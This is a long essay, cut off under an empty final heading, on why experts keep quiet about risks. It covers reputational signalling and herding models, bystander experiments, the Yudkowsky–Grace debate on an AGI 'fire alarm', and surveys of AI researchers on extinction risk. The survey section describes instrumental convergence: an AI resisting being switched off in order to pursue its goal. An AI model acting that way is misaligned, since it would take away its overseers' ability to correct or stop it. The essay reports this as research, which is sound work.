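In the first round, if the messages carry any information, biased advisers must say "real" more often than honest ones. If they didn't, saying it wouldn't hurt their reputations, and they would always say it. Saying "real" therefore lowers an adviser's reputation, even if she turns out to be right. Suppose biased advisers always say "real", and the decision maker starts out 80 per cent sure that an adviser is honest. When she says "real", her reputation falls to 50 per cent if she is wrong and 75 per cent if she is right. When she says "not real", it rises to 100 per cent even if she is wrong, because only honest advisers say that.

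An honest adviser who has seen evidence must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, telling the truth is her best choice in Morris's model unless the next decision matters about 34 times as much as this one. If the decision maker is only 50 per cent sure that she is honest, the figure drops to 12. These thresholds are high if "the next decision" means a single piece of advice, but less so if it stands for the rest of a career. Morris also shows that the first-round reasoning is the same whatever her reason for valuing her reputation, including jobs and promotions.

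Once honest advisers start to say "not real" against their evidence, to distinguish themselves from biased ones, the decision maker gives that answer less weight. One more false "not real" then does little harm, so it becomes easier to justify. Saying "real" becomes less persuasive and more damaging to an adviser's reputation, so biased advisers have less reason to say it too. If advisers care enough about future influence, the result is what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the decision maker learns nothing about the question or the adviser. That is worse than the last row of the table, where the decision maker can at least identify the enthusiasts.

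In Morris's model, information is certain to be lost only when the present decision is unimportant compared with later ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the adviser knowing how important the decision is. An early warning about a remote technology may seem unimportant when she decides whether to risk her credibility on it.

Morris's model also doesn't produce complacency, because the decision maker understands why advisers keep quiet. Their silence only leaves him uninformed. For silence to make a society complacent, people have to read it as a sign that experts aren't concerned. When the silent experts misread one another in this way, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others don't.

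The decision maker would not necessarily do better if he stopped judging his advisers. His suspicion makes biased advisers exaggerate less and helps him learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can outweigh the loss of honest warnings, and there is no such loss if honest advisers tell the truth anyway.

### When the honest adviser speaks anyway

Advisers can lose credibility by saying what they believe even when forecasts resolve quickly. In Morris's model, the truth comes out before the next decision, yet an adviser with an 80 per cent reputation who has evidence and says "real" can expect to fall to 69 per cent on average. That is little better than the 67 per cent the adviser would fall to if the truth never came out.

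Better evidence helps more. If her evidence were right 95 per cent of the time, being proved right would leave her at 79 per cent, almost where she started. With perfect evidence, an adviser who cares enough about the future can always tell the truth, because the decision maker can treat any false report as proof of bias. The same is true if she can prove afterwards what she saw. Early forecasts of a transformative technology usually meet neither condition, because they rest on judgement and may take decades to check.

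The decision maker could also pay the speaker for accuracy. Morris rules this out by assumption because he has public debate in mind, where nobody has a contract with the speaker. His result need not apply to a forecasting tournament with prizes.

Tenure protects a professor's job, but the adviser in Morris's model has no job to lose. She fears that people will discount her advice, and a tenured professor can fear that as much as anyone. A strong reputation for honesty is better protection, because the credibility she loses by saying "real" shrinks towards zero as the decision maker becomes certain that she is honest. Loury calls a similar advantage "natural cover" and gives the example of Richard Nixon, whose long record of anti-communism let him change American policy towards China.

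A speaker's reputation doesn't always protect them. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament and a known opponent of Nazism, had to resign after he described too frankly why so many Germans had admired Hitler. Loury admits that this case doesn't quite fit his theory, since nobody thought Jenninger was a Nazi.

Anonymous advisers have no reputation to protect, so they treat every round as if it were the last. Honest advisers tell the truth, but biased ones no longer have a reason to restrain themselves. This makes anonymous and signed forecasts harder to compare. If anonymous forecasts of a dramatic technology are higher, some of the difference may come from sober people who now dare to say what they believe, and some from enthusiasts who had been toning down their signed forecasts.

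Morris also assumes that everyone knows which way the biased advisers lean. If equal numbers lean each way, neither message suggests bias, and honest advisers can report what they saw. But this works only when there are just two possible messages. With a range of possible answers, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle, which hides a different kind of information. In a field with both promoters and professional debunkers, an expert with strong evidence might therefore give a moderate forecast where she would otherwise have said nothing.

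An adviser is also more likely to speak if she likes telling the truth for its own sake, even if nobody believes her. A listener may worry more about incompetence than bias. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a listener who has to tell experts from quacks, and its finding that the experts tell the truth is robust.

### Being wrong in company

People can also stay silent because they want to look competent, as Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* with a model of company managers. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either smart or dumb and doesn't know which. Smart managers receive useful evidence about whether the investment will pay, and dumb ones receive noise. The second manager sees what the first one did. Employers then see both decisions and the outcome, and judge each manager's ability. The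 managers care only about that judgement.

The important assumption is that smart managers tend to see the same evidence, while dumb ones see unrelated noise. Two managers who agree are therefore more likely to be smart, and two who disagree can't both be smart. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sums up the attraction of copying as "share the blame".

Her simplified version of the model makes it easy to work out an example. Suppose half of all managers are smart, and a smart manager's evidence is right three times in four. The first manager declines to invest, but the second has evidence in favour. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so she thinks success and failure equally likely. If the market expects her to follow her own evidence, these are the chances it will give that she is smart:

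| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She copies the first manager | 64% | 50% |
| She goes alone | 50% | 17% |

Being wrong alone ruins a manager's reputation, while being wrong along with others leaves it unchanged. Even being right alone gains her nothing, because the disagreement counts against her. She does better to copy others, and once people in the market realise that she would do so regardless of her own evidence, they learn nothing from her decision. Scharfstein and Stein point out that this is rational for the manager but wasteful for society, because her evidence is lost.

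Tenure should help more here than in Morris's model, because these managers worry only about the labour market. Making decisions anonymous would remove the motive completely. Quick results would make little difference, since the figures in the table already assume that the outcome is visible to the market. A famous forecaster has more reputation to lose, but *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* contains a model in which, contrary to earlier predictions, a high reputation makes people herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can better withstand a bad outcome.

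Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers' evidence to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in the symmetric version of the model this is true only when success and failure start out equally likely. Otherwise, managers can herd even if their evidence is independent, because they are most likely to look smart by giving the answer that already seems likely.

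Their result applies even to a single expert with nobody to copy. With the numbers above, an average manager's evidence is right 62.5 per cent of the time, because half of all managers are only guessing. She acts on it only if the starting probability of success is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. Outside that range she gives the expected answer whatever she has seen.

If everyone gives a technology a 10 per cent chance, an expert with favourable evidence of that quality should raise her estimate to about 16 per cent. If someone asks her for a yes or no, she will say no to protect her reputation, but she would say no even without a reputation to protect, because she still thinks the technology unlikely. Nobody can tell from her answer which motive produced it. Ottaviani and Sørensen make a related point about investors, who may copy one another for the sake of their reputations or because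 other people's decisions are evidence. In some cases the two motives lead to exactly the same behaviour.

A lot of information can be lost this way without anyone being dishonest. Suppose ten experts have independent evidence of this quality, favourable for eight and unfavourable for two. Pooling it would raise the probability from 10 per cent to about 70 per cent, yet if each expert answered alone, all ten would sincerely say no. Asking for a probability would reveal the difference between 10 and 16 per cent, if the experts were willing to give one.

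### What experiments have found

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared college students' private and public answers to sensitive social and political questions. Concern for their image changed their answers, and the public ones were less informative. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50 per cent and says the students were at universities in California. An earlier version of Braghieri's paper (2021) reports a greater loss when the audience is partly naive, which supports the idea that silence does more harm when listeners take it at face value.

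This is good evidence that people shade what they say in public, and that listeners lose information when they do. It is weaker evidence for Morris's mechanism, because the students were protecting their image and had no future advice to give. They were also talking about politics, where an unwelcome opinion can look like a moral failing. An unusual forecast about a technology may carry less stigma, or a different kind.

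The evidence on herding is less favourable to the theory. Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, set up a laboratory market in which some participants invested one after another and others, acting as employers, set their wages. The employers could see the investments but not how able the investors were. Many investors followed an established trend even when no reputations were at stake, and adding reputations did not seem to produce much more herding. Most of the herding would have happened anyway, though someone who saw only the investments might have attributed it to fear for reputation.

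## How silence is mistaken for disagreement

Unlike the decision maker in Morris's model, real listeners can easily mistake an expert's silence about a danger for a lack of worry. When experts make this mistake about one another, the resulting pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with ordinary disagreement.

Suppose that seven of the ten engineers in a department privately think it should plan for a new technology. Nobody brings it up, and each of the seven stays quiet because the other nine seem unconcerned. To an outsider, the department looks as if it has considered the technology and dismissed it. If the engineers were split five to five, they would need evidence about the technology to settle the matter. Since most of them already agree, telling them so might be enough.

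To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to ask each member of the group for her own view and her guess at everyone else's, because counting who speaks isn't enough. The researcher then compares the guesses with the group's actual views.

### The smoke-filled room

In the best-known experiment on how people read one another's calm, published by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three students, none of whom knew that the smoke was part of an experiment.

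Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three. If the students had behaved as they did alone, when a quarter of them failed to report it, at least one person would have done so in 98 per cent of groups. Only one of the 24 students reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. In the five groups where nobody reported it, the students stayed even when the smoke made them cough.

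Eight groups is a small number, and one more report would have raised the figure from 38 to 50 per cent. But the general finding has wider support. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed a large body of research showing that people are less likely to help when others are present. Latané and Darley took up the subject after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which her neighbours supposedly watched without acting. That account was inaccurate, as Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy* explains, but the psychologists who publicised the errors still found the experiments persuasive.

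The effect also depends on how clear the danger is. In an experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help her, against 6 per cent of those with a companion. When he was large and frightening, and the woman was obviously in trouble, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. Most dangers from new technologies are remote or disputed, which makes them closer to the case of the skinny man.

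Some bystanders do nothing even though they haven't misread anyone. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had people overhear an epileptic seizure while believing either that nobody else could hear it or that one or four others could. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, but only 62 per cent of those who believed there were four others did. They couldn't see the other listeners, so they couldn't have mistaken anyone's calm for a sign that all was well, but they could hope that somebody else would act. An AI researcher who leaves the warnings to better-known colleagues is in a similar position. Telling her that they share her worry might even make her less likely to speak.

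The students who stayed in the smoke reportedly said that they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that people who see others relaxed don't interpret a strange event as dangerous. If so, an anonymous poll of the room would have found little hidden fear, because the students had seen one another stay quiet and had come to sincerely doubt that there was reason to worry.

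A few experts who keep quiet out of embarrassment could leave many of their colleagues genuinely unconcerned. Those colleagues might have reached a different view if the few had spoken up.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He observes that people who hesitate over smoke from under a door will walk out when an alarm rings, even though smoke is better evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. He argues that they leave because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

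Yudkowsky concludes that people misunderstand their own hesitation. Someone who sits watching smoke thinks she is unsure whether there is a fire. If that uncertainty were holding her back, she should hesitate even more at a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Since she doesn't, he thinks her feeling of uncertainty is really a fear of embarrassment.

Many people in 2017 thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe, and expected some later event to make it clear when to start. Yudkowsky objected that a distant date is a poor excuse for doing nothing. He used a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. He argued that anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing which work could safely begin later.

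Yudkowsky's main objection was that the event would never come. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, according to Yudkowsky, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that feeling is the same whether it is decades away or nearly finished. Anyone outside the leading project knows even less than Wright or Fermi did. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers also judged how far away AGI was by how hard their work was with current tools, although the tools kept improving.

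Yudkowsky attended a conference where most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. To test their confidence, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Yudkowsky thought people with a real basis for predicting decades ahead would have had such answers ready. He also mentions that two other famous researchers on the panel had said nothing while their colleagues agreed with one another. He doesn't say what they believed, but the audience could easily have counted them as part of the consensus.

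Yudkowsky therefore predicted that people would be able to dispute any sign short of a working AGI. Sceptics could always say that the latest achievement had needed less intelligence than people expected, and he thought they had been largely right to say so when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. He expected people who were waiting for agreement to still be waiting when AGI arrived. He had seen the same habit in donors to his institute, who planned to give "next year" and were often still planning to give "next year" a year later. He advised people to act even though they felt uncertain. He thought even someone determined to put off the work should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety plan they could, and then publish it.

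Yudkowsky offers a test for readers who think AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years and who hesitate over a policy. They imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same odds and thinks the policy is right. If their hesitation disappears, he says, the date was never the reason for it.

This test proves less than he suggests, because other people's agreement changes more than the risk of embarrassment. Their agreement is also some evidence that the policy is sound, and it may be what makes the policy work. Slowing down may achieve little if one laboratory does it alone, but it could achieve a lot if a hundred do it together. Someone who hesitates to act alone but not with others may therefore be clear about her reasons.

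### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who were with actors stayed in the room even while an alarm rang. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers were apparently reluctant to leave before finishing or paying for their meals. She isn't sure how good the evidence for that explanation is.

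When alarms do work, she thinks they probably work in several ways. They wake people up and make a noise that nobody wants to sit through. In a school or dormitory, anyone who ignores one is breaking a rule and will get into trouble. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to other than her own judgement. These possibilities weaken Yudkowsky's inference about hesitation, because people who leave to obey a rule or escape a noise haven't shown that embarrassment kept them in their seats before.

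Grace thinks groups usually escape danger by talking. For example, one person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and wonders if it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step people adjust their concern to what the others have said, until the group is either worried or reassured. Embarrassment slows this down, and people often make their first remark as a joke so they can retreat from it. But each person who takes the danger seriously makes it easier for the next to do so, and a single ally can make a big difference.

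Most of the risks that societies have acted on seem to have had no single alarm. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on the gases that damage the ozone layer, but a few worried people had already been investigating them. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, after concern had spread from a handful of scientists, and others opposed those scientists to the end. During the covid pandemic, concern rose and fell in waves without general agreement. The bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to an alarm that the whole world heard, but Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

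Grace also questions whether the group in the smoke experiment was mistaken. Three people have more information than one, and shame may usefully restrain those who panic too easily. Plenty of people express alarm on thin evidence, especially when their political side approves. A person who hesitates to walk out may be less afraid of looking frightened than of presuming to lead a group that doesn't follow her. Grace still thinks social pressure works somewhat more against showing fear than in favour of it. She advises people to allow for that bias when they weigh the evidence, but doesn't think the lack of an alarm is itself a reason to act immediately.

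Someone could accept all of this history and still regret that there is no alarm. If nothing produces common knowledge of most dangers, groups have to rely on slow, awkward conversation, which often fails. The world did badly against covid, and neither the Challenger space shuttle nor the Chernobyl reactor had an alarm that stopped people in time. Grace's examples show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not that it grows fast enough. She comes close to conceding this when she says the way people handle risks in conversation doesn't look obviously up to the challenge of AI. She also points out that fire alarms don't occur in nature. People build them and agree in advance what to do when they ring, and could do the same for AI.

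### The argument since 2017

Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs of approaching AGI would remain arguable has held up well. He imagined future sceptics objecting that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42 per cent of AI experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

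Yudkowsky's picture of people stuck in their seats has held up less well. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, prominent researchers signed public warnings, and the head of DeepMind now gives a date for AGI in interviews. Each person who spoke up made it easier for others, much as Grace described, and no single event made all this acceptable. Yudkowsky allowed that people might start to talk about AGI being ten or fifteen years away shortly before the end, so he could reply that the end is near, which nobody will be able to settle until AGI arrives.

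The reply to Grace also still holds, because she was explaining how concern spreads, and people who discuss a threat slowly can run out of time to prepare a defence even if they reach the right answer.

Neither essay shows how much of the earlier silence came from experts misreading one another. Yudkowsky infers the misreading from an experiment with students, and Grace relies largely on introspection and everyday examples. Researchers studying other subjects have measured such misreadings directly.

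### Measuring what people think others think

The largest measurement covers climate change. *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, which the researchers wrote for Carbon Brief, discusses a survey in which interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries the same questions in 2021 and 2022. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would. A majority was willing to give in 114 of the countries, but in 110 most people thought the willing were a minority.

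Some of the 69 per cent who said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month may have overstated their generosity, since they could say yes to an interviewer without having to pay anything. If so, people who guessed 43 per cent may have been closer to the truth than the survey result. Some evidence from the United States counts against this explanation, because people there who said yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than people who said no. But they might still not give 1 per cent of their income every month.

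The researchers didn't test how people would respond to learning the true figure. People whose guess about others was one percentage point higher were about half a point more likely to be willing themselves. If the higher guess caused the greater willingness, closing the 26-point gap would add about 12 points to the share who are willing. But generous people may just assume that others are like them, in which case correcting people's guesses would do much less.

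In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested a correction of mistaken beliefs about what others think in Saudi Arabia. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about thirty men from the same area. The average man knew half the others in his session. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a later national survey, 82 per cent of respondents agreed and 92 per cent underestimated the figure.

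The researchers also checked whether men were giving the answer they thought respectable. They gave some respondents in the national survey a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal which. By comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about women's work, they estimated that 80 per cent agreed with it, almost the same share as when they asked directly.

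Half of the participants in Riyadh then saw the true result for their session. Every man chose between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among men who hadn't seen the result, 23 per cent chose the service. Seeing the result raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the wives of men who had seen the result were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16 per cent, against 6) and to have had an interview (about 6 per cent, against 1). The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work.

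The researchers also worked with a survey company that offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in person for 20 per cent more pay. When the company told women that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home, the share choosing the in-person job rose from 18 per cent to 33 per cent.

Silence probably helped sustain the mistake. In another survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many Saudi men said they rarely discussed the question with male friends and relatives. These men greatly underestimated the support, while those who discussed it often were nearly right. This is only a correlation, but it is what pluralistic ignorance would produce.

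### Has anyone measured this among AI experts?

The closest study is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with some thirty statements, four of them about AGI and major risks, and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. One reason for asking was that a young researcher might avoid a subject she thinks important because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that her field doesn't value it.

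Only narrow majorities agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for the field and that recent progress was a significant step towards it. The strict form of pluralistic ignorance doesn't fit well here, because opinion was too evenly divided for either side to have been a large hidden majority. If these researchers had learned what their colleagues believed, they would have found real disagreement. But a large majority agreed that AI could plausibly change society this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If researchers have kept quiet about a belief that most of them share, it is more likely to be this one.

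Some of the clearest misreadings ran in the opposite direction from the one Yudkowsky had in mind. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. Michael and colleagues note that social media can amplify prominent or controversial voices, and enthusiasts for scaling may have seemed more numerous than they were. From a correction, researchers would have learned that sceptics were a large majority, a few months before ChatGPT's release made the enthusiasts' view look much more plausible. Correcting people's beliefs about their colleagues can make them more willing to say what they think, but it doesn't show who is right.

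The survey has other limits. The 327 researchers in the main results were about 5 per cent of those eligible, and Americans were heavily over-represented. Respondents also guessed in bands 20 percentage points wide, too coarse to reveal a small mistake.

No one appears to have told AI researchers what their colleagues believe and tested whether they act differently as a result. The Riyadh design could easily be adapted for this. Half of the sample would see the true figures, and then everyone would choose between a small payment and giving a public talk, under their own name, on how to prepare for AGI. If more of the informed half than of the other half chose the talk, misreading their colleagues' silence would be part of the reason AI researchers stay quiet.

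## What AI researchers and officials say in private and in public

If AI researchers keep quiet to protect their reputations, they should express more worry in surveys that don't publish respondents' names. The main results of three recent surveys of this kind look hard to reconcile. In one, the typical researcher gave AI at least a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, more than three-quarters of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the largest, only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

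### Asking for a probability

Katja Grace, who disputed Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms, also leads the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results from October 2023. The team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 per cent.

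All respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent.

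The researchers also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. To answer it, respondents didn't have to assume that such machines would exist.

| How likely is it that... | Median answer | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | 5% | 47% |
| the same thing happens because people can't control advanced AI? | 10% | 51% |
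| AI causes it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each question, and chance could explain the difference between 47 and 51 per cent. Because people answer in round numbers, a few extra answers of 10 per cent can also double the median. But the medians followed the same pattern in 2022, and respondents were inconsistent elsewhere too. They gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

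The 5 per cent is more a rough impression than a calculation. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

The other answers help explain how a researcher can sound calm in public without hiding anything. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. One of these researchers could truthfully tell a journalist that she is optimistic about AI. More than half of those asked also said that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

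### The dispute over wording and funding

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many are written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He thinks almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions. This is a fair criticism of the question about five outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which produced similar or slightly higher figures.

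Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. This objection is harder to answer, because "severe disempowerment" could mean anything from a permanent dictatorship to an economy that no longer needs people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was a small part. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claim more than the survey supports.

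Another worry is that people who say 5 per cent may mean something far smaller. In an experiment by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would type 0 or 1 per cent, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. That makes it unlikely that people simply typed the wrong number, but it doesn't show that they hold the belief firmly enough to act on it.

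Critics also question the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and AI Impacts has received grants from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats advanced AI as a major threat. Grace answers that she could easily find funding for this kind of work and had no need to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, at $50 each, to get a broader sample, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it on purpose. But funders can influence a survey without anyone being dishonest, because an organisation that cares about extinction will ask about it. This explains why the survey included the question, but not why so many respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more.

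The 85 per cent who didn't reply to the survey are a bigger problem. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally ignores strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects the survey attracted junior people and those keen to have their say. She also points out that Grace left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have had other priorities.

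Grace gives good reasons to doubt that worried people inflated the result. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who said they had given the subject little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent.

She has less evidence about people like Dietterich, who refuse because they dislike the questions. Based on a tiny poll, she says they could make up about one in ten non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many. If they did, and all of them would have answered zero while the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more would fall from 58 to 53 per cent. The median would not change, and it would take a much larger boycott to alter the main result.

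### Asking for agreement

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people to ask how far they agreed with a series of statements, and 111 answered. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The others he approached included about 100 doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that also funded his work.

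Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (Field's summary says 78). Safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of the sample, so even if all of them agreed, about three-quarters of the other respondents did too.

However, such a statement is easy to agree with. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The two shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least one respondent in five agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that the public hears too much about AI catastrophes and still want the people who build AI to worry about them.

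Field also asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things in pursuing them. For example, almost any goal could give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. Only 21 per cent knew this term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. But 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so many respondents must have accepted something like the idea without knowing its name.

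Field thinks some of the scepticism about AI risk comes from not having read the research. Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. If Field is right, and if the subject's reputation put the sceptics off reading the research, their doubt is sincere but stigma helped to cause it.

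But this pattern would also appear if worry led people to read more. Field gave each respondent a short text to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other new technologies, and their opinions hardly changed. The unfamiliarity may also be ordinary. Forty-three per cent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory that nobody finds embarrassing. Researchers specialise, and many don't know the vocabulary of neighbouring fields.

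### Asking for the greatest worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take an unpaid survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses, from 4.3 per cent of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, less than the 5.1 per cent for hype.

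The size of each share depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0) were separate categories. Together with existential risk, they add up to 12 per cent at most, since one answer could belong to as many as three categories. That total would exceed the share for malicious use, but the various kinds of misuse, combined in the same way, would come to nearly 25 per cent. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she did most of this sorting. She acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", but she still concludes that fears about advanced AI made up a small share of the answers.

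### Why the three results fit together

| Survey | Answers analysed | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Estimate the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10% |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 111 | Say whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
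| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | Name the one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |

Every AI researcher could give extinction a 5 per cent chance without any of them naming it as their greatest worry. A homeowner may think there is a 5 per cent chance that her house will one day burn down, and agree that homeowners should be concerned about fire, but still say that her leaking roof worries her most. A researcher who ranked extinction second would be among the 97 per cent who named something else.

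There is direct evidence that the difference in results comes more from the question asked than from who was surveyed. Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the manipulation of public opinion ranked second. People from the sample behind the alarming 5 per cent thus put an everyday harm first, much as the London team's respondents did.

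O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The last criticism is unfair to a survey that covered eleven scenarios and let people add their own. AI Impacts criticises the London survey for its low response rate and for reporting no effort to reduce the bias this can cause. The London team accepts that its respondents were probably not perfectly representative. But the two surveys asked such different questions that their results could differ this much even if both samples were perfectly representative.

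Few people mentioned human extinction when answering the open question, which suggests that many of the probabilities in Grace's survey were not firmly held. Someone who really expected a one in ten chance of extinction would probably find it more worrying than fake news, unless she thought it was far in the future. The answers also count against the idea that a large body of researchers is privately terrified and afraid to say so, because respondents could have said so anonymously in a sentence and most wrote about something else.

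### The same answer for seven years

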